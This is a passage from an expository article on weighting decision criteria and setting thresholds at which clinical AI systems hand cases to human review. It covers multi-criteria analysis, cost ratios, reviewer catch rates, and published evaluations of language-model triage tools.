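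The invented ward patient makes a small worked case. With instability at 0.8, urgency at 0.4 and loss of reserve at 0.5, the score reaches 0.6 when:

0.8 × w₁ + 0.4 × w₂ + 0.5 × w₃ ≥ 0.6

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If all sets of weights that meet these conditions are equally likely, exactly one-third of them lead to escalation. Those sets average about 0.61, 0.17 and 0.22, while the sets that leave the patient with the agent average about 0.19, 0.42 and 0.39. A clinical team can decide which average is closer to its own priorities without first agreeing on exact weights.

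Partial agreement narrows the result considerably. If the team agrees only that instability matters at least as much as urgency, and urgency at least as much as reserve, six-sevenths of the remaining sets of weights lead to escalation. Both fractions are calculated by treating all permitted sets as equally likely, which is a choice, and neither is the probability that the patient needs help.

*A state-of-the-art multi-criteria model for drug benefit-risk analysis* (Tervonen, Hillege and colleagues, 2010) applied the method to four antidepressants, drawing both the weights and the clinical results at random. An expert ranked six criteria for mild and for severe depression. The rankings differed only in efficacy, which came last for mild depression and first for severe. Fluoxetine came first in 30% of draws for mild depression and 1% for severe, while venlafaxine rose from 21% to 40%.

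The method can also separate doubt about weights from doubt about evidence. Tervonen and colleagues held the weights at the average of the sets that favoured fluoxetine and varied only the clinical results. Fluoxetine came first in only 48% of draws, so even someone who shared those priorities could not be confident in the choice. In other cases the weights hardly matter. *Applying Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis to Comparative Benefit-Risk Assessment* (Tervonen, Naci and colleagues, 2015) compared statins and found that fluvastatin was likely to be its decision maker's preferred drug, however much information about preferences the analysis included.

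A ranking that stays the same under every change of weights can still depend on the formula that combines the scores. *A Comparison of Various Aggregation Functions in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov, 2021) used simulations to test four ways of combining benefits and risks. One of them, the Scale Loss Score, raises the inverse of each criterion's score to the power of its weight and adds up the results, so the loss grows without limit as any criterion approaches its worst value. Suppose one drug scores 0.05 on benefit and 1 on safety, another scores 0.5 on both, and the weights are equal. A weighted sum ranks the first drug higher, 0.525 to 0.50, even though it has almost no benefit. The Scale Loss Score ranks the second drug higher because its loss is lower, 2.8 against 5.5.

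Menzies and colleagues found that this score and the product gave more intuitive recommendations than the sum in most scenarios, and that both were less sensitive to correlation between criteria. Their judgment of what is intuitive partly reflects the principles they started from, one of which rules out treatments with extremely low benefit or high risk. A designer who accepts those principles should rerun the comparison with another formula as well as other weights.

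### Measuring effective weight

A stated weight may differ greatly from a term's influence on the scores of real patients, as with the EuroSCORE term in the surgical priority formula. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, give a definition from educational and psychological testing:

effective weight = covariance of (weight × term) with the total score ÷ variance of the total score

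The effective weights of all the terms add up to 1. In the ward score, if the six signs were independent and equally common, the effective weights would be about 0.45 for instability, 0.48 for urgency and 0.07 for loss of reserve, although the stated weight of reserve is 0.2. Instability and urgency reinforce each other because they share the same vital signs. Doubling the stated weight of reserve to 0.4 would raise its effective weight from 0.07 to 0.34. On a real ward the signs would occur together and at different rates, so a hospital would have to calculate these figures from its own patients.

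Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the effect with a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If all three scores have the same spread but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each of those two has nearly three times the influence of publications, measured by its squared correlation with the total. Unequal spread distorts influence too. If publications have seven times the variance of the other scores and nothing is correlated, they have seven times the influence. (The paper gives 49 times, but this is an arithmetical slip.)

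In six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, the stated importance of components often differed greatly from their actual importance. Because of correlations in the data, often no set of non-negative weights could achieve the stated importance.

Effective weights can be negative. Suppose a formula weights benefit at 0.8 and safety at 0.2, both terms have equal spread, and safety has a correlation of −0.7 with benefit. The effective weight of safety is then about −0.16, so safer actions tend to get lower scores even though safety's weight in the formula is positive.

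A mismatch between a term's weight and its effect on the scores isn't always a fault. If clinicians set the weights by comparing definite amounts of benefit and harm, those trade-offs remain correct even when a term barely varies among this month's patients. The designer should check the term's range and its overlap with other terms before changing its weight. But a hospital that tells its staff that reserve makes up a fifth of the score should know that reserve may account for far less of the difference between patients' scores.

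### When the decision depends on the weights

In *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It*, Sengupta and Panda (2026) argue that clinical AI should rely less on exact scores and more on comparisons that hold across all plausible probabilities and preferences. The two dermatologists don't report an experiment, but several of the rules they discuss can be tried on the renewal assistant.

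Suppose the clinicians on a panel give harm a weight anywhere from 10 to 50, so the highest risk they would accept ranges from about 9% down to 2%. Suppose also that a renewal request has a 4% chance of harm, and that a clinician reviewing such requests would catch half of the harmful renewals and approve all the others.

| Action | Utility if harm weighs 10 | Utility if harm weighs 50 | Worst result | Largest regret |
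|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 0.56 | −1.04 | −1.04 | 1.04 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Send to review | 0.46 | −0.34 | −0.34 | 0.34 |

An action can be ruled out as dominated if another is at least as good under every plausible weight on harm and better under some. No action is dominated here, because renewing is best for weights below 15, review for weights between 15 and 33, and declining for weights above 33. If the clinician caught every harmful renewal, review would have a utility of 0.66 whatever the weight on harm. It would then dominate both alternatives, and people could choose it without agreeing on weights.

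Maximin selects declining, the action with the best worst-case result. This rule doesn't account for how much a patient would lose if the lower weights were right. It also relies on the unrealistic score of 0 for declining.

An action's regret at a given weight is how far its utility falls short of the best action's. Minimax regret selects the action whose largest regret across the weights is smallest. Here that action is review, which is never far from the best. Sengupta and Panda warn that regret requires subtracting utilities, so it makes sense only on a scale where differences are meaningful. The result also depends on the range of weights. If the highest plausible weight were above 61 instead of 50, minimax regret would select declining too. The designer therefore has to defend the ends of the range instead of a single weight.

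Sengupta and Panda would also let safety override lesser considerations. In their example, methotrexate could harm the liver of a patient with severe psoriasis and a history of alcoholism. In a weighted sum, many small conveniences might outweigh that danger. They instead class each drug's risk as low, moderate or high, and remove any drug for which a lower-risk alternative exists. Taken literally, this rule keeps only the drugs in the lowest risk class that has any, so a low-risk drug that barely worked would eliminate every effective drug with moderate risk. A designer would need to set a minimum benefit first, and would still have to decide where moderate risk ends and high risk begins.

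When a decision remains fragile, Sengupta and Panda recommend collecting more information, asking the patient about preferences, or abstaining. For an automated system, this can mean escalating whenever defensible weights give different decisions. The three sets tried on the ward score give the same decision for 53 of the 64 combinations of signs. Escalating whenever at least one set gives that decision would cover 24 combinations, only two more than the published rule. Allowing every possible set of weights would raise the number to 37, including patients with normal vital signs whose only abnormalities were mental state and urine output. This approach is therefore practical only if the designer limits the sets to those that somebody is prepared to defend.

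The clinician who receives such a case also has to weigh the considerations, perhaps without stating how. But the clinician can ask a patient on a blood thinner how they weigh a bleed against a stroke, which a panel setting general weights could not do. The handover message should therefore include the trade-off that the decision depends on.

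## Setting the threshold for human review

After choosing the terms and weights, the designer has to decide when the system should escalate a decision to human review. The cost ratio, k, is the number of unnecessary escalations that people consider as bad as one missed escalation.

Let *p* be the probability that a case needs a human. If the system keeps the case, the expected cost is p × k. If it hands the case over, the expected cost is 1 − p. Escalating is therefore cheaper when:

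p > 1/(1 + k)

A cost ratio of 5:1 gives a cut-off of 1/6, or about 17%, and 10:1 gives 1/11, or about 9%. A panel that can't choose between 5 and 10 can count how many of its patients fall between 9% and 17%, because the choice affects only those patients.

This reasoning is older than clinical AI. In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described a treatment threshold, a probability of disease above which treating a patient is better than not treating. Their 1980 paper, *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, added a diagnostic test, which produced two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests and acts on the result in between. In pattern recognition, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits C. K. Chow's 1970 work with the version of the reject option in which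 a classifier abstains when the expected loss from a mistake exceeds a fixed penalty for abstaining.

### Adding the reviewer

A clinician's review works much like a diagnostic test. Suppose a review costs *c*, a harmful renewal costs *h*, and the reviewer catches a share *s* of harmful renewals while approving all the safe ones. Every review costs c, and it prevents a harm with probability s × p. Review beats automatic renewal when:

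p > c/(s × h)

In the renewal example, c is 0.3 and h is 20. If the reviewer catches 90% of harmful renewals, the threshold is 0.3/18, or about 0.017. If the reviewer catches half, the threshold is 0.03. With a perfect reviewer, it is 0.015, the value Chow's rule gives.

There is also an upper threshold, because declining scores 0 whatever the risk. With a catch share of 0.9, review has an expected utility of 0.7 − 3p, which falls below zero when p exceeds 0.23. The assistant therefore renews when p is below 1.7%, sends the request to a clinician when p is between 1.7% and 23%, and declines when p is above 23%.

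| Chance of harm | Renew | Review, 90% caught | Review, 50% caught | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 5% | −0.05 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 30% | −5.30 | −0.20 | −2.60 | 0 |

A weaker reviewer should receive fewer cases, because sending a request to someone who rarely finds the problem adds work without adding much safety. With a catch share of 0.5, the review zone covers only risks from 3% to 6.4%. Below a catch share of about 0.32, the zone disappears, and the assistant does best to renew when the risk is under 4.8% and decline when it is higher.

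The cost ratio and the reviewer formula give the same threshold when the ratio accounts for the harm the reviewer prevents. With a catch share of 0.9, reviewing a harmful renewal saves 18 on average and lowers utility by 0.3, so failing to escalate one loses 17.7. An unnecessary review loses 0.3. The cost ratio is therefore 17.7/0.3, or 59, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 59), or 0.017. If a designer picked 10:1 because it sounded cautious, the assistant could renew at risks of up to 9%, where renewing has an expected utility of about −0.9.

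### How the assumptions move the thresholds

The lower threshold is most sensitive to calibration. If the true risk is twice the model's estimate, the assistant should escalate at an estimated risk of about 0.8% instead of 1.7%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. A renewal service could similarly set a threshold for each group of drugs if the model overestimated the risk for some groups and underestimated it for others.

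The formula also treats the catch share as constant, but a clinician and a model may miss the same things. If both miss a certain drug interaction, the clinician will catch fewer harms among the requests that the model rates as safe, and the lower threshold should be higher. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) gives some reason for concern. It models a mammography algorithm that settles the clearest cases and leaves the others to radiologists. Calculations that treated the radiologists' and the algorithm's scores as uncorrelated did not match the performance projected from the radiologists' actual readings.

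Real reviewers also reject some safe requests. If the reviewer in the example rejected 10% of them, the lower threshold would rise from 1.7% to 2.2%.

The upper threshold depends heavily on the unrealistic score of 0 for declining. If declining scored −1, it would rise from 23% to 44%, while the lower threshold would barely change, from 1.7% to 1.8%. A clinic can therefore set the lower threshold, where review begins, with some confidence while it is still unsure when, if ever, the assistant should refuse a request by itself.

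### Finding the zones from safety targets

Some hospitals may find it easier to state how reliable automatic decisions must be than to put a number on harm. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* presents a framework that lets them start from reliability targets, called Safety-Aware Receiver Operating Characteristic (SA-ROC). An ordinary ROC curve plots the share of true cases caught against the share of non-cases wrongly flagged as the cut-off moves. SA-ROC marks which parts of that curve are reliable enough for automatic action and sends cases in the uncertain gray zone to human review.

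The hospital sets a minimum for the share of patients above the upper cut-off who have the disease, and another for the share below the lower cut-off who don't. The software then tries every score in the hospital's past data as a cut-off and makes both automatic zones as large as these minimums allow.

The researchers tried this on 1,000 screening mammograms, 400 of them with cancer, using two commercial algorithms that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. One algorithm ranked patients better overall, with an AUROC of 0.928 against 0.882. But when the target allowed no missed cancers, it could rule out cancer in only 167 women, while the other could do so in 290. A hospital that wanted to spare radiologists from reading the lowest-risk scans would have bought the wrong product if it had compared only AUROC.

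But that comparison rests on very few patients. When the target allows no misses, the cut-off sits at the score of the lowest-scoring cancer, so one unusual tumour determines the size of the whole zone. The cut-off was also chosen to miss no cancers in the sample, so finding none missed there is guaranteed. Among new patients from the same population, on average about one cancer in 401 would score lower than all 400 in the sample. The researchers acknowledge that their thresholds may be unstable at such strict targets.

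Whether a zone meets its target also depends on how common the disease is. In a sample where 40% of women have cancer, a zone might meet a target of 95% true cancers. If only 1% had cancer and the algorithm scored women with and without cancer as before, about 22% of women in that zone would have it. The researchers simulated rates down to 1% and call for validation at several centres.

A target for a whole zone can also allow bad decisions near its edge. Suppose 900 renewals each have a 0.5% chance of harm and another 100 each have a 5% chance. The average chance is 0.95%, so a target of 99% harmless renewals lets the assistant approve all 1,000. Yet for each of the 100 riskier requests, the expected utility is −0.05 for renewal and 0.55 for review. The cost-based threshold avoids this problem because it applies to each request.

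SA-ROC can also work from utilities. The hospital assigns a value to each correct decision, each kind of error and each handover, and the software searches for the two cut-offs with the highest total. Every handover has the same value, whereas in the renewal example the value of a review falls from 0.64 at a 2% risk to 0.40 at 10%, because the reviewer misses some of the harm.

The utility assigned to handing a case over to human review can determine the outcome. Under a policy that treated a missed cancer as unacceptable, the best solution cleared nobody, although the same algorithm had been able to clear 167 women without missing a cancer. A handover must therefore have been given at least as high a utility as a correct all-clear. A team that chose these utilities to prevent missed cancers would also have given up the time savings, perhaps unintentionally.

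### When reviewers are short of time

A fixed threshold works only if a reviewer is available for every case that crosses it. If a clinic can review 40 requests a day and 100 fall in the review zone, it should rank them by the gain from review, which is the utility of review minus the utility of the better automatic action.

| Chance of harm | Better automatic action | Gain from review, 90% caught |
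|---|---|---|
| 2% | renew | 0.06 |
| 3% | renew | 0.24 |
| 4.8% | either | 0.56 |
| 10% | decline | 0.40 |
| 20% | decline | 0.10 |

Clinician review helps most at a risk of about 4.8%, where renewing and declining score the same. A clinic that reviewed the riskiest requests first would spend its time on cases the assistant could decline with little loss, at least if declining really scored 0.

Suppose the clinic has time only for reviews that gain at least 0.3. The review zone then shrinks at both ends, from 1.7–23% to 3.3–13.3%. Doubling the cost of a review to 0.6 would have the same effect, and the cost ratio would fall from 59 to 29. Two clinics that agree on how bad a harmful renewal is can therefore need different cost ratios if one has more reviewers. Since requests arrive throughout the day, a clinic would in practice choose the cut-offs that fill its reviewers' time on average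 and adjust them when staffing changes.

Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared a threshold with a ranking in a simulated emergency department with 500 patients, 50 scanning slots and 30 monitored beds. The threshold policy served patients whose predicted risk exceeded a set level until no slots or beds were left. The ranking policy ordered patients by how much a slot or bed would reduce their risk, multiplied by the severity of their condition. Both used predictions with an AUROC of 0.85, but the ranking produced 18% to 25% more utility, and its advantage grew as capacity shrank.

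Much of that result follows from the design. The ranking maximises nearly the same quantity that the simulation uses to score both policies, and it uses estimates of how much each patient would benefit. A real hospital would have to obtain those estimates, which is harder than predicting risk. The percentages are weak evidence of what a hospital would gain, but the simulation shows that two policies can use equally accurate predictions and get different results.

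Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, explain why risk alone is a poor guide. A risk score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, but not whether intervening would change it. They apply their method to bail decisions in Utah, where they distinguish defendants who would avoid rearrest with or without cash bail, those who would be rearrested either way, those whose rearrest cash bail would prevent, and those whom cash bail would make more likely to be rearrested.

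The same groups exist among renewals, since a review can prevent a harm, fail to prevent it, or cause one by delaying a drug that the patient needs. Suppose one request has a 4% risk because of an old kidney test, and a clinician would catch 90% of such problems. Another has a 4.5% risk of an unpredictable bleed, and a clinician would catch 20%. Review raises expected utility by 0.42 for the first patient and lowers it by 0.12 for the second. A risk score would still rank the second request higher for review, because it leaves out the value of the information that a review provides.

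Capacity limits also change what happens to the model's recommendations. In *Authority-Preserving Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Assistants* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a model proposed how urgently a specialist should examine skin lesions in 3,967 photographs. Simulated clinics then applied their own rules to the proposals. The scoring penalized under-escalating a high-risk lesion more than over-escalating. Clinics with a cap on urgent referrals changed 34% of the proposals, nearly always to something less urgent, and each change lowered the score by 2.18 points on average. Clinics that set a minimum urgency for safety changed 28%, with no clear effect on the score.

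Even the average loss from the cap depends on whether the researchers give equal weight to each photograph or each lesion. When they weighted lesions equally, the loss over all cases fell from 0.744 points to 0.056, a loss that could be due to chance. The high-risk lesions had more photographs each, so the original calculation, which weighted photographs equally, counted the mistakes with the largest losses several times.

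### Cost ratios hidden in language models

Anyone can calculate the ratio at which a rule written in code weighs one type of error against the other. A language model that tells a patient whether to go to hospital also makes this trade-off, but nobody has stated the ratio. A safety test of a consumer product led researchers to ask what such ratios are and whether a hospital can change them.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 vignettes (short descriptions of invented patients) and made 16 versions of each by varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. The tool chose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. Three physicians had set the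 correct levels in advance. In 64 answers about clear emergencies, the tool sent the patient to the emergency department 31 times (48%) and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours the other 33 times.

Those 64 answers came from only four vignettes about two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acid builds up in the blood. The asthma attack produced 28 of the 33 misses. In a supplementary test on stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reactions and tears in the aorta, the tool missed none of 128. The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the tool recognises emergencies in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the tool fails when the danger lies in how a condition is developing.

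Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked whether the tool had misjudged the risk or put too little weight on missed emergencies. Their main analysis left out 384 of the 960 cases, those in which the physicians were unsure whether an urgent patient needed the emergency department immediately. The remaining 576 cases included the same 64 emergencies. The tool caught 48% of these emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily.

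The researchers could not rerun the tool, so they tested six models, including GPT-5-mini, which the tool reportedly used. They used separate queries to ask for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for a decision, so that neither answer could influence the other.

All the models ranked patients well. The four in the main comparison (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5) had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. When given no instruction about priorities, the models other than GPT-5-mini caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

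Which end of those ranges is better depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary visit. Catching 94% of emergencies with a 12% false alarm rate would mean about four missed emergencies and 61 unnecessary visits. Catching all of them with a 28% false alarm rate would mean 143 unnecessary visits, which is worthwhile only if a missed emergency is at least 21 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. In these vignettes, one patient in nine has an emergency. If it were one in a hundred, a missed emergency would have to be about 264 times as bad, so a hospital can't copy an operating point from a test set with a different mix of patients.

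The researchers inferred each model's cost ratio from the probability at which its decisions switched from staying away to going to hospital. A model that refers patients only above a probability of 0.2 behaves as if missing an emergency were four times as bad as an unnecessary visit. When the decisions did not switch cleanly at one probability, the researchers used a statistical model to find the best-fitting switch point, and the resulting rule generally reproduced 80% to 100% of the decisions. This analysis used a larger set of 1,248 cases and did not need the physicians' answers.

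The unprompted ratios ranged from moderately to strongly in favour of safety, and varied by model and by the setting for how much a model reasons before answering. But a recovered ratio depends on the model's own probabilities, and most of the models were poorly calibrated. If only 5% of the patients to whom a model assigns a 20% risk have emergencies, its apparent ratio of 4:1 is really 19:1.

The researchers then stated a ratio in the prompt, using seven values from 1:100 to 100:1, and recovered the ratio again.

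| Model | Reasoning | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | any setting | followed it closely |
| GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash | on | followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash | off or minimal | hardly changed |
| Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 | any setting | moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes |

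Stating the probability threshold instead of the cost ratio gave similar results. A hospital that writes "10:1" into a prompt therefore still has to measure which ratio its model applies.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that unstated priorities explain much of the consumer tool's failure. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught was roughly 50% higher than the tool's, with no increase in unnecessary visits. The lack of an increase weakens their explanation, because a lower threshold alone should catch more emergencies but also cause more false alarms. It means the tool also used the information less well than the model's probabilities allowed.

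They acknowledge this gap and suggest that the tool may not follow a single, consistent trade-off. They also note that OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions and safeguards, and that the version tested is no longer available. The question also differed, since the original test required a choice among four levels and the new one asked for yes or no.

The small number of emergencies also limits the reanalysis, because the high AUROCs in the main comparison are based on the same two conditions. The larger set contains 640 emergencies, including many in which the physicians were unsure whether the patient needed hospital care immediately. The AUROCs on that set were lower, between 0.88 and 0.94.

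Newer models also seem to differ in more than their priorities. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems, using 150 answers from each. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. If the models differed only in their thresholds, the one that least often recommended too little urgency should have most often recommended too much. But ChatGPT-5.5 also recommended too much urgency least often, in 5.3% of answers compared with 6.7% and 7.3% for the other two, although those differences could be due to chance.

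A hospital can avoid relying on the prompt by asking the model only for a probability and applying the threshold in code. Yamin and colleagues describe how to set the threshold. Clinicians review a sample of local cases and state a cost ratio, and software finds the threshold with the lowest total cost on that sample. If the model overstates every risk, the best threshold rises to compensate. This works as long as the model ranks patients well and the relation between its stated risks and the outcomes stays the same, so the hospital has to repeat the process periodically.

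### Cases for a human at any score

For the gravest harms, the review threshold can be too low for a clinic to confirm that its patients' risk falls below it. With a blood thinner whose average harm scores −60, review is worthwhile above a risk of about 0.56%. To be reasonably sure that a group of patients is below that level, a clinic would need about 540 renewals without any harm. For a harm scored at −1,000, the threshold is 0.033% and the clinic would need about 9,000 such renewals. Few services will have that evidence for each drug, so sending every request for a drug with harms this severe to a clinician is more defensible than trusting a predicted risk of 0.02%.

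Refusals are another candidate for human review. The three-zone rule lets the assistant decline high-risk requests because the expected utility of review is below zero, but that calculation includes only two options for the clinician, approving or declining. A clinician can also change the dose, choose another drug or arrange for the patient to stop safely. A clinic can ensure that only people refuse requests by sending every request above the lower threshold to review, but this takes more of the reviewers' time.

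A fixed rule also has to trigger reliably. ChatGPT Health has a banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 14 vignettes about such patients, and it appeared for only four. For one man who had thought about taking an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the vignette described only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger he was in. Designers should therefore test a fixed rule on versions of the same case that differ only in irrelevant details.

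## Testing the escalation rule before it is used

Any escalation threshold depends on estimates of each case's risk and of how much the reviewer will catch. The designer can check both on past or invented cases before the rule affects a patient.

### What to measure

Suppose the designer of the renewal assistant tests four escalation rules on 1,000 past requests, 20 of which would do harm if renewed. The assistant renews every request it doesn't send to a clinician. The clinician catches half of the harmful requests they review and approves all the safe ones.

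| Requests sent to the clinician | Missed escalations | Harm rate among kept renewals | Harmful renewals in total | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2.0% | 20 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 6 | 0.75% | 13 | 0.66 |
| 600 | 2 | 0.5% | 11 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0 | none kept | 10 | 0.48 |

With 200 reviews, the assistant escalates 14 of the 20 harmful renewals (a sensitivity of 70%) and 186 of the 980 safe ones (a specificity of 81%). The clinician prevents seven harms, or one for every 29 reviews. The clinic needs the number of reviews per harm prevented to judge whether the rule is worth its staff's time.

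Overall results can hide a failure in one group of patients. The same rule might escalate 13 of 15 harmful renewals among patients with full records, but only one of five among patients who rarely see a clinician. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) plots AUROC for each patient group against the share of cases the system handles without human review, which shows whether one group's AUROC falls behind as that share grows. Five harmful renewals are too few to establish that the rule works worse for one group, so a designer may have to collect extra cases from small groups.

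### Why error on the kept cases misleads

In the table, average utility is highest at 200 reviews, but the harm rate among kept renewals falls with every increase in the number of cases the clinician reviews. A designer who considered only the harm rate would therefore send every case to the clinician.

Research on selective classification often reports error rates among a model's most confident answers. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a language model was wrong on 7.3% of 1,218 test prompts. Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, 2.6% were wrong, and among the top 35% none were. A reviewer can use these figures to decide which answers to accept unchecked, but they don't measure how well anyone would handle the other 65%.

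Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, proposed counting every error, whoever makes it:

joint error = (model's errors on kept cases + doctors' errors on referred cases) ÷ all cases

A plot of the joint error rate against the share of cases referred starts at the model's own error rate and ends at the doctors' rate. Referring cases at random gives a straight line between the two, and referring them by a useful measure of certainty gives a curve below that line. The lowest point on the curve shows how many cases to refer if errors are all that matter.

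The test used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres, and about 14 doctors assessed each examination. At the best referral rates, the model and doctors together did better than either alone. On images from unfamiliar scanners, the combination raised the F1 score, a measure that balances missed cancers against false alarms, by about 4% and took 75% less of the doctors' time. Going above the best referral rate made results worse, because doctors then replaced correct predictions with wrong ones.

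In their reply to peer reviewers, Konuk and colleagues reported that a threshold chosen on one set of patients worked nearly as well on others from the same hospitals. At hospitals new to the model, the threshold referred too few cases, although doctors and the model together still did better than either alone. Konuk and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of local cases and doctors' assessments before choosing the threshold.

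One peer reviewer objected that the method needs a doctor's answer for every test case, which few studies can collect. Studies usually simulate the doctors instead. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used radiologists' actual readings of 324 chest X-rays to test learned deferral, in which a second model learns when to hand a decision to a human. The ordinary version was right 92.0% of the time, the same as the AI alone. A version that could also show the radiologist the AI's suggestion was right 97.5% of the time and handed over 38% of decisions.

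However, a version given only the finding in question, such as an enlarged heart, did just as well. It had to treat every X-ray alike for a given finding, so a fixed list assigning each finding to a reader could have been just as accurate. The researchers also pooled up to ten radiologists into a single reader, whereas a real case goes to whoever is on duty.

### Whether reviewers behave as the calculation assumes

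Even real readings can mislead if the doctors didn't know that an AI had declined to answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested whether that knowledge matters. They gave 259 clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how they would treat each patient. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of them.

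Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced the wrong predictions and a few of the right ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the second group got that message.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
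|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. The rate of missed treatments was 42%, whereas a calculation based on the clinicians' unaided decisions would have predicted 31%. The increase in missed treatments was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and two points among those who had, though the study was too small for a firm comparison.

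Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians read the message as a sign that the disease was absent. The AI still showed its predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may also have drawn attention away from the missing prediction. A renewal assistant that hands over the whole request might not have this effect. But even if clinicians catch 90% of harmful renewals in ordinary work, its designer can't assume a catch share of 90%. Clinicians need to review test cases with the actual handover message on the screen.

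### A direct test of a weighted escalation score

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of a rule like the general formula in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*. They wrote 40 scenarios about updating records, finding evidence, answering patients' messages and routing calls to a nurse line. Each scenario had two wordings and five versions, which made 400 invented episodes. One version was complete, one left out a decisive fact, one added an outdated summary, one added a contradiction, and one introduced a warning sign after the request.

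The model could answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) also separates asking the patient for information from handing the case to a clinician. In one refill scenario, the right action was to answer if the record was complete, ask if the dose was missing, and escalate if symptoms of an overactive thyroid appeared late.

Five open-weight models, with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters, chose an action and stated their confidence. The researchers used a plain prompt and a second prompt with a checklist of problems to look for and a warning that missed escalations do more harm than unnecessary ones. They then calculated a risk score from each answer to the second prompt:

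R = w_u × (1 − confidence) + w_c × conflict + w_m × missing + w_h × high risk

The last three terms are either 0 or 1, depending on whether a text search finds phrases such as "does not match", "not stated" or "shortness of breath". If R reaches an upper threshold, the controller escalates the case regardless of what the model chose. If R falls between the lower and upper thresholds, the controller changes an answer into a request for clarification. Otherwise, it leaves the model's choice alone. The controller can therefore add escalations but not cancel them.

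Suppose all four weights and the upper threshold are 0.5. A refill request includes a late message about palpitations, and the model responds with a confidence of 0.9. The request scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, so the controller escalates it.

To choose the weights actually used, a program tried all 625 combinations of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 with different thresholds. It kept the settings with the highest utility on 80 episodes, and the researchers tested them on the other 320. With so many combinations and only eight scenarios behind the 80 episodes, the search could easily have fitted peculiarities of those scenarios.

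The utility gave 1 point for each correct decision about escalation and subtracted 1 for an unnecessary escalation and 5 for a missed one. Compared with the correct decision, a missed escalation therefore loses 6 points and an unnecessary one loses 2, which gives a ratio of 3:1 in the threshold formula. Zheng and colleagues call it a 5:1 ratio, which leaves out the point earned for a correct decision.

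| Model | Missed: checklist prompt | Missed: controller | Unnecessary: checklist prompt | Unnecessary: controller | Utility: checklist prompt | Utility: controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97% | 16% | 0% | 15% | −0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90% | 16% | 0% | 15% | −0.69 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48% | 12% | 1% | 17% | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46% | 16% | 2% | 17% | 0.11 | 0.46 |
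| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 24% | 2% | 7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Two trivial rules, escalating every case and escalating none, provide baselines for these utilities. Of the 320 test episodes, 100 needed escalation, so escalating every case would score (100 − 220)/320, or −0.375, and escalating none would score (220 − 500)/320, or −0.875. With the checklist prompt alone, the two weakest models did worse than escalating every case, and the weaker of them, at −0.82, did only slightly better than escalating none. The controller scored 0.45 to 0.54, well above both baselines but far from the maximum of 1.

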